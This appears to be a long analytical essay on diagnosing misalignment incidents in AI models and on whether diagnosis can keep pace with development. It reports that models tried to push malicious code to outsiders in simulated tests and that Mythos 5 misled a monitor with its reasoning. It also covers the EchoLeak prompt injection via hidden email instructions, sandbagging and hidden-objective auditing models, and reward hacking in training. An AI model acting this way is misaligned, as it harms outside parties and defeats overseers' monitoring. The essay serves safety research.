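AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% (one run in 300), and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, although it usually wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

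AISI is cautious about explaining the improvement in the Claude models. While working on the task, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment, because the newer models may have behaved well only when they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents AISI as more certain than this, saying that it credits awareness of being evaluated while Anthropic credits better training.

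The test may overstate the danger if the model attacks more freely than it would in reality because it thinks its targets are simulated, or understate the danger if the model holds back because it thinks someone is testing its alignment.

Anthropic's evidence for better training is inconclusive. The alignment environments lowered the biased-reasoning score in the Mythos 5 comparison, but that score also comes from simulated scenarios. Training on impossible tasks that reward stopping could teach a model to stop, or only to recognise tests where stopping is the right answer.

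Looking inside the models could help more with this problem than it did with the original diagnosis. Researchers could subtract a direction for evaluation awareness from Mythos 5.1, as Lindsey's team did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and run it through AISI's 100 scenarios. If its rate stayed close to 0.3% even though it no longer seemed to recognise the test, better training would be the more likely explanation. If the rate rose towards the 60% of Mythos 5, most of the improvement would be due to the model recognising the test. They would also need to run the usual control, which subtracts random directions instead.

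METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating too. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four of the company's incidents and gives it access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's view of a different document and is based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. METR's wider access may let it examine the training decisions that AISI could only guess at.

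## Safety-science objections to looking for a single root cause

Anthropic found no definitive root cause for the Claude incidents, and many accident researchers would say none existed. In their view, serious failures happen when several things go wrong together, and the investigator chooses which one to call the root cause. If they are right, researchers who look for the feature behind a misbehaviour may be wrong to assume that a single feature caused it.

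### The objection in four premises

The physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise on hazardous systems such as hospitals and power plants, calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". The case against root causes, as Cook and other accident researchers make it, has four premises:

1. An accident needs several conditions, and none of them is sufficient alone.
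2. Most of these conditions had existed for some time without causing harm.
3. Naming one of them as the root cause reflects where the investigator stopped looking.
4. Repairing that one leaves the others in place, and they can combine into a different accident.

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, traced several disasters to mistakes that people had made long before anyone could recognise an emergency. Each mistake was necessary for the disaster it contributed to, but none could have caused it alone. Cook explains that such flaws look minor at the time because the system has enough defences to keep working despite them.

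The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), discusses the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. A worker left out a disk while washing pipes, after the company had already eliminated refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced its workforce. A similar leak the year before had not been catastrophic. Leveson argues that if the worker had inserted the disk, something else would have triggered an accident.

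Removing one necessary condition would have prevented that accident, but the plant would still have been prone to another. Leveson quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen making the same point about accidents in general. The objection is therefore mainly about the next failure, which is also what matters to the developer of the next model.

Rasmussen (1991), in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argued that finding causes after an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule", a practical decision about where to end the analysis. Leveson shows how much this decision can matter with a crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot who wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo typed R into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon, and the plane turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the wrong turn:

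- The captain skipped the usual check by the other pilot.
- The pilot changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path.
- The chart identified Rozo as R, but the computer did not.
- The computer didn't warn the pilot that the first beacon on its list was not the closest.
- The airline had not trained its pilots for this problem.
- The chart's publisher had not told airlines about the discrepancy.
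- No international standard covered such databases.

Each is enough to explain the turn, so an investigator's choice among them may depend more on the investigator than on the crash. Sidney Dekker's chapter *Cause is Something You Construct* describes the pressure to choose one. People find an unexplained failure frightening, want to start on countermeasures, and sometimes want someone to punish.

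Investigators of AI models also have to decide where to stop tracing causes. Suppose GPT-4o flattered users because a particular direction was too active. Training had strengthened that direction, perhaps through the thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI used those ratings because it was focusing on short-term feedback. A researcher with a sparse autoencoder will tend to stop at the direction, because the autoencoder can't reveal the earlier causes.

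### Accident theory applied to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its data, its review process and the incentives of the people who run it. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) One example is a model that helped decide which patients should get extra care. It used past healthcare costs to estimate how ill people were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Looking for a faulty component inside the model might have revealed nothing, because a model can predict costs perfectly and still make this mistake.

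Kroll and colleagues criticise AI safety research for concentrating on the model. They count alignment, steering and interpretability among the field's narrowly technical approaches, and say that many such approaches confuse safety with better functioning. This criticism is fair to make of a developer who ablates a feature and then declares the system safe, but less fair to make of diagnosis in general, which can lead from a feature to the data or reward that strengthened it. Kroll and colleagues also recommend traceability, or keeping records that connect a system's behaviour to the decisions behind it. Anthropic's search for a training origin depended on such records.

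Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that accident investigators use for human error. They sort the factors behind an incident into three groups:

- System factors include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools).
- Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters.
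- Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The scaffolding failed to filter the email or block the leak, and Copilot had access to an inbox where outsiders could put text. The model either misidentified the hidden commands as the user's or detected that they were suspicious and followed them anyway. The researchers can't tell which from public information. Because the output is the same in both cases, analysing the model's internals could help, but it would clarify only one of the factors.

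*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that official reporting forms differ on whether they ask for a root cause. The European Commission first asks for the likely cause and leaves definitive root causes to a final report. The OECD lets people filing a report distinguish a direct cause from a contributing factor and describe failures in the data, model and wider system. A developer who has to name one root cause on a form needs a rule for when to stop tracing causes back, and readers won't know what the rule was unless the developer explains it.

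### Whether neural networks are too complex to explain

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott apply a similar argument to the model itself. They regard a neural network as a complex system, in which behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers can explain a model by tracking neurons. They also argue that because a model's weights can take up terabytes, any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out a great deal, probably including unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

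Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a Google DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but these components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that removing entire layers from a model often changes its behavior very little.

This is a strong argument against trying to explain a whole model, a goal that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has also moved away from. A diagnosis only has to explain why one model misbehaves more than another, and that explanation may be short even if neither model has a short description. But the warning about unusual cases still applies, because an explanation that fits the usual test questions could miss the misalignment that Dubiński's team found by asking for answers as Python strings.

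Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them. This is very close to steering with a persona vector, so their objection applies much more to tracing individual neurons and circuits than to finding a direction for flattery.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related argument that running a complex agent in its actual environment is generally the most efficient way to predict its behaviour. Even if this is true, investigators have a different task. They already know what the model did and want to know which change would have prevented it. Running the model again can help them find out.

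### Rerunning the failure

A developer can copy a model, restore the transcript of an incident, change one line and run it a hundred times, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Nobody can test the cause of the Bhopal disaster this way, because that would mean rebuilding the plant and repeating the day with the disk in place. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than the living things biologists are still working to understand, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

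A model is closer to a closed system than an agent is, because an agent may act on websites and people that nobody can reset. Ezell and colleagues point out that reconstructing an incident can require complete logs, the same version of the model and the same runtime environment. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic deleted most inputs and outputs after 30 days, and had agreements with some customers to store none of theirs. Nobody can rerun an organisation's decisions either, such as OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic GPT-4o.

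Researchers can rerun a model, so they can test parts of the objection that accident researchers usually have to argue from history. The claim that accidents need several conditions fits the real incidents well. Each of the GPT-4o changes had looked beneficial on its own, and the Claude attacks needed both a live internet connection and a model that would explain away evidence. The claim fits less well when a model has a strong tendency to misbehave. Copies of GPT-4o trained on wrong health advice gave misaligned answers about 60% of the time, which doesn't require an unlucky coincidence. Cook's theory is about well-defended systems that seldom fail, whereas a model that fails this often is more like a defective product.

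A condition can exist in a model without causing harm. GPT-4o had a toxic persona latent before anyone fine-tuned it on bad data. In most of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned actions affecting outsiders. With AI models, researchers can do more than call a condition latent, because they can measure how often it leads to harm and how that rate changes when they alter something else.

Investigators choose where to stop, but the choice doesn't have to be arbitrary, because they can look for causes that someone can change. Leveson complains that investigators stop too soon, especially when they want someone to blame. In a review of recent aerospace accidents involving software, Leveson found that in most reports, investigators blamed the operators without finding out why the operators had made their errors. A diagnosis that ends at a feature also stops too soon if the developer can still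 find out what strengthened the feature.

Hindsight can also affect which cause investigators choose. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues discuss how knowing the outcome influences what people call an error. Researchers who know that a model became malicious may judge its features with the same bias. This is another reason to steer the model with the candidate features before reading their descriptions, as Wang's team did.

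Cook's claim about repairs is partly wrong for AI models. Cook argues that the same accident is very unlikely to happen twice, because the mixture of hidden flaws keeps changing. But a released model's weights don't change by themselves, and many people send it similar prompts, so it can fail in the same way thousands of times. Fixing even one condition can prevent a lot of harm in that case. The claim is more convincing across model generations, because a flaw that survives in the training data may combine with new tools or abilities.

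Repairs can also cause new failures. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft with a backup system to protect it against software errors. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the system that managed the backup. Inoculation prompts carry a similar risk, since they can become triggers for the behaviour they were meant to prevent.

But Leveson also gives an example that supports looking inside a system. In the nineteenth century, high-pressure steam boilers often exploded, and engineers added safety devices without success because they didn't understand what was happening in the boilers. Accident rates fell quickly once they understood this.

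Some repairs work without a complete diagnosis. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) rejects Charles Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable in certain complex systems. They argue that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents by removing hazards, and can limit the damage from others without predicting every cause. For example, a ship needs lifeboats whatever might make it sink. Disconnecting Anthropic's tests from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents, whatever the models' reasoning, but that fix wouldn't suit an agent that needs the internet to do its job.

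### Two factors that cause failure only together

Ablation can identify a root cause if the factors behind a failure act independently, but not if they interact. Researchers would remove each factor in turn, measure how much the failure rate falls, and call the factor with the largest effect the root cause.

Suppose testers send malicious emails to an assistant like Copilot. It leaks data only if its model obeys hidden instructions and its email filter is missing:

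| | Filter missing | Filter working |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeys hidden instructions | 60% leak | 0% leak |
| Model ignores hidden instructions | 0% leak | 0% leak |

Either retraining the model or adding the filter cuts the leak rate from 60% to 0%, after which the other fix changes nothing. An engineer who retrains the model first therefore attributes all 60 percentage points to the model. One who adds the filter first attributes all 60 to the missing filter, and both have measured correctly.

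Averaging over the two orders gives each factor 30 points. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a consistent way to divide the blame, but it always gives equal shares to two factors that cause failure only together. The developer can't use it to work out which factor is easier to fix or more likely to return in the next model.

In practice, each factor may also do some harm alone. Suppose the original model still leaks 10% of the time with the filter working, because some emails get through. The retrained model leaks 2% of the time without the filter and never with it. The points attributed to each factor are then:

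| Order of repair | Model's obedience | Missing filter |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model, then add the filter | 60 − 2 = 58 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Add the filter, then retrain the model | 10 − 0 = 10 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Average | 34 | 26 |

A typical ablation study removes each factor separately from the complete system. Here it would find effects of 58 and 50 points, which add up to 108 points for a failure rate of only 60%. A clearer report would say that the model's obedience causes 10 points alone, the missing filter causes 2 alone, and the combination adds another

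60 − 10 − 2 = 48.

No experiment can show how much of the 48 is due to either factor, because the 48 exists only when both are present. The same is true of an effect that requires two features inside a model.

With ten factors, testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 experiments. If one of the factors is in the training data, half of those experiments would need a model trained without it. Researchers will usually have to limit their tests to a few pairs that they have reason to suspect.

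### When one direction has most of the effect

A single internal factor sometimes accounts for nearly all of a behaviour. For instance, ablating one direction almost eliminated misalignment in a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This is good evidence against the view that networks are always too complex for simple explanations.

But that result comes from a narrow fine-tune, not from production training. Some other narrow fine-tunes kept about half of their misalignment after a similar ablation. Potts, who is optimistic about interpretability, concedes that it played no publicly known part in finding or fixing GPT-4o's sycophancy.

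Even a direction with a large effect is only one of several conditions for harm. The Qwen model harms someone only if a developer trains it on bad advice, a user asks a question that brings out the misalignment, and no one catches the answer first. Changing any of these could prevent the harm.

### Reporting contributing factors

If the objection is right, a diagnosis should list the contributing factors and give the evidence for each. It should also say how certain each one is. Sidhu and colleagues describe an existing classification system for AI incidents that labels each technical cause as either "known" or "potential". For the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, a more detailed list might look like this:

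| Contributing factor | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet connection | The model could not have reached outside systems without it | Certain |
| No plain statement that the host was real | Adding one stopped attempts by the original route | Strong, at the point where researchers added it |
| Biased reasoning | Fresh copies usually recognised the tool outputs as real, but the original run rarely did | Strong that it occurred, weaker that it caused the attack |
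| Too few alignment environments in training | A copy that trained on more of them had a better biased-reasoning score | Moderate, because the rewards also differed |
| Doubts that the model did not write down | Two methods of reading activations gave weak signs of them | Weak, with no test of their effect on actions |
| Monitor misled by the model's reasoning | It flagged far more actions when it could not see the reasoning | Strong, but this monitor read transcripts only afterwards |

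The list should also include any combinations that researchers have tested. In this case, they could run the released Mythos 5 and the copy trained on more alignment environments through a simulation of the incident, with and without a plain statement that the host is real. If the copy behaved well even without the statement, the developer could focus mostly on training. If it behaved well only with the statement, the next model would probably need both the training and clearer information about its surroundings.

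## Whether diagnosis can keep pace with model development

Even a well-supported list of contributing factors can't help the next model if the developer has already chosen that model's data and environments. The last premise of the case for diagnosis is that researchers and developers can finish in time. That depends on how long a diagnosis takes and how often developers commit to training a new model.

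### A timing model

Let D be the number of days between the first occurrence of a failure and the day someone notices it. Let A be the days researchers need to analyse it, and R the days the developer needs to repair the data or environments. The developer settles a new training plan every C days. If the failure first occurs just after one plan is final, later plans follow after C, 2C and 3C days, and the fix is ready after D + A + R days. It therefore enters plan number

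n = (D + A + R) / C, rounded up.

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| Case | D | A | R | Total | C | Total / C | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 50 | 30 | 110 | 120 | 0.92 | 1 |
| C halved | 30 | 50 | 30 | 110 | 60 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Analysis ten times as fast | 30 | 5 | 30 | 65 | 60 | 1.08 | 2 |
| Detection ten times as fast too | 3 | 5 | 30 | 38 | 60 | 0.63 | 1 |

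With C halved, one model goes into training with the fault before the fix is ready. Much faster analysis doesn't prevent this, because detection and repair alone take all 60 days. The formula also assumes favorable timing. If the failure first occurs the day before the developer settles a plan, that plan also goes ahead with the fault, and n rises by one.

A shorter release cycle can mean that an extra model has the fault before the fix is ready, even though the fix takes no longer. If the developer is dividing the same progress into twice as many releases, the extra model may do little additional harm. A shorter cycle is more worrying if each new model is as large an advance as before, because the fault is then in a more capable model.

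Automation can speed up development and analysis together. Suppose it makes both s times as fast but leaves detection and repair unchanged. Then

(D + A/s + R) / (C/s) = (sD + A + sR) / C.

The analysis keeps pace with model development, but the other two steps count for s times as much. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports one estimate of s from METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of this, although it had no controlled experiment. With s = 1.9, the first row of the table becomes (57 + 50 + 57) / 120 = 1.37, so the fix misses a generation that it would otherwise have reached.

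### The 2026 incidents in days

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so D was between 12 and 16 weeks, and nearly all of that time passed before anyone looked. A fourth incident, from January, took at least six months to find, partly because the first search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts.

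The analysis produced a public account after seven days, preliminary findings after 39 and the full assessment after 48. The seven-day account put most of the blame on the test setup, and Anthropic later explained that wanting to disclose the incidents quickly had limited its early analysis. If the company had settled on a training plan in the first week of August, it would have based the plan on the wrong diagnosis. The separate incident at the AI Security Institute took longer, with Anthropic publishing its assessment 80 days after the institute's report.

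The best guide to R is a repair from April, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and it reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them.

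If detection takes 100 days, analysis 48 and repair 30, the total is 178 days, more than half of which is detection.

### Release dates as a stand-in for C

Developers don't publish the dates on which they settle training plans, but they do announce releases:

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
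| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |

By 9 September 2026, 216 days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had three newer models in production (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5), so the average time between releases was at most 72 days.

If C is about 75 days, the 178 days come to 2.4 cycles, and the fix reaches the third plan. This roughly matches what happened, since Anthropic had already trained Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 when it published the assessment. If Anthropic had noticed the failure within a day, the total would have been 79 days, and the fix would have missed the first plan by only four days.

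Release dates are a poor measure of C because a developer may test a finished model for weeks, keep it for internal use, or train several models at once. Some releases also share pretrained weights and differ only in later training. The developer probably finalizes pretraining data less often than reinforcement learning environments, so C depends on what needs repair.

Plans can also change during a run. In February 2026, the model that became Mythos Preview began leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version. The formula doesn't cover fixing the same model, which was possible here because someone was watching the run and the fault was visible in the model's outputs.

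### How quickly auditors find a planted fault

Researchers can measure the speed of diagnosis by planting a fault in a model and timing the search for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the reward models that scored it. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using dictionary features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

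This is encouraging for developers, who have that access, but the game doesn't show how much the internal methods contributed. The game also took a lot of work. Kocher and colleagues note that some auditors failed even after tens of researcher-hours. They also describe a harder game, in which auditors examined two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three normal ones. The auditors correctly classified only one of the five.

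AI agents have since taken over some of this work. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent with access to interpretability tools found the root cause of a planted fault in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Repetition is cheap for agents. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 0.75.

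But someone would still have to recognise the right answer among ten reports, and the attempts probably aren't independent, because copies of one agent tend to overlook the same things.

Later agents did better on easier targets. A GPT-5 agent that used activation differences identified the broad training topic of 91% of narrowly trained models, but few of the details. No published success rate seems to exist for agents diagnosing a fault that nobody planted in a leading model, so the speed of automated diagnosis on real failures is largely unknown.

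### What research agents can do unaided

Diagnosis involves a lot of ordinary research work, such as writing code, running experiments and reading logs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how much of the company's research work agents complete without help. According to The Rundown AI's summary, in October 2026 agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

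The averages combine kinds of work at which agents perform very differently. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Diagnosis needs both kinds of work, because looking for early signs of a fault resembles checking a run, while steering or recording activations in a very large model requires changing the code that runs it. If the same pattern holds for interpretability, agents will speed up detection more than they speed up experiments on a model's internals.

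Automated search can already cover far more transcripts than people could. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 77 years to read those at one minute each. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Agents are also speeding up model development, which diagnosis has to keep pace with. By spring 2026, automation was helping Anthropic produce training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

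### Whether most neurons are already legible

Analysis would be much quicker if researchers could read a new model directly, without first training or rebuilding a dictionary for it. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly can. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

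Cammarata thinks the field misread such cases, and that a neuron usually starts with one function and gains related ones. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which Cammarata calls poles. About 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

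The essay calls itself a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In a companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used agents to write descriptions of neurons and concluded that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. If this holds up, researchers could start comparing a new model's neurons with the old model's as soon as training ends.

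Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) gives two more objections. Chris Potts of Stanford calls the post little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

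Part of the disagreement is probably about what it means to understand a network. A researcher can know what activates every neuron and still not know why the model attacked a real company, because the behaviour depends on how the neurons interact. Suppose an explanation involves 20 neurons, each with an independent 90% chance of doing only what its description says. The chance that all 20 descriptions hold is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At 97%, Cammarata's figure from smaller samples that counted only strong activations, it is 54%. Researchers can catch some errors with ablation, but that also takes time.

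Larger models also give researchers more to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many of its most active neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged, testing 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Agents could easily describe the extra neurons, but diagnosis depends on explaining how they interact, which would be harder.

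### Checking what automated analysts find

Reading a model's written reasoning and asking it questions are two of the fastest ways to analyse a failure, and the ones Anthropic's investigators trusted most. Both get less reliable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is partly why Lindsey's team has made unspoken misalignment a priority. Investigators then have to rely more on resampling and interpretability tools, whose results need more controls.

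Anthropic used AI graders to classify much of its evidence and could not check all of their outputs by hand. The investigators preferred to compare results between conditions, but this doesn't cancel out a grader's mistakes when they differ between the conditions. For example, a grader that accepts a model's excuses will be more lenient in the condition where the model makes more of them.

Automated analysts may also have the faults they are looking for. The monitor that missed most of Mythos 5's harmful actions in the main incident was built on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly worse than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's test of biased reasoning. This doesn't prove that a shared fault was responsible, because a persuasive argument might also have misled a monitor without that fault. Running the same transcripts past monitors built on models from several developers would help show which explanation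 is right. If only the Claude monitors were misled, a shared fault would be more likely.

Developers can reduce the risk by hiding the suspect model's reasoning from some of the analysts and testing all of them on planted faults. They can prepare both before an incident, so these precautions need not add much to A. Retraining a model to confirm that a fault originated in training takes longer, and agents can't do much to shorten a training run.

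### Lengthening the cycle

If D, A and R won't shrink fast enough, developers can make C longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines possible American legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI systems from improving their successors without human guidance. It suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one.

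Anthropic has taken two smaller steps itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of future models. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment.

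A six-week delay postpones the next plan directly. In the earlier example, where a fix took 178 days and C was 75, the plans fell on days 75, 150 and 225. A 42-day delay moves them to days 117, 192 and 267, so the fix reaches the second plan instead of the third. A waiting period may not postpone the next plan, because the developer can still settle it with the help of older models, but it gives researchers time to examine the new model before it influences the next model. Anthropic's 48-day analysis would fit into a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one.

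Critics object to the proposals for different reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the first essay, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A company in that position sets its own C and profits from keeping it short. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with parts of the proposed legislation but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that its race to superintelligence pushes others to race too. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the voluntary wait is much shorter than the proposed legal one.

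There are also arguments against waiting longer. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A developer that waits alone may also lose its lead to a competitor. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Delay can also slow safety work. OpenAI wrote in September that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, so keeping a new model out of research could mean diagnosing failures with weaker tools. Anthropic's 14-day rule largely avoids this problem because it covers only capabilities research. A newer model is also sometimes safer. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did less harm than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulations, so holding them back until the diagnosis was complete could have kept Mythos 5 in use for longer.

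A longer cycle helps most when the developer already knows about the fault. Anthropic took at least six months to notice the January incident, about twice the longest wait Amodei suggests.
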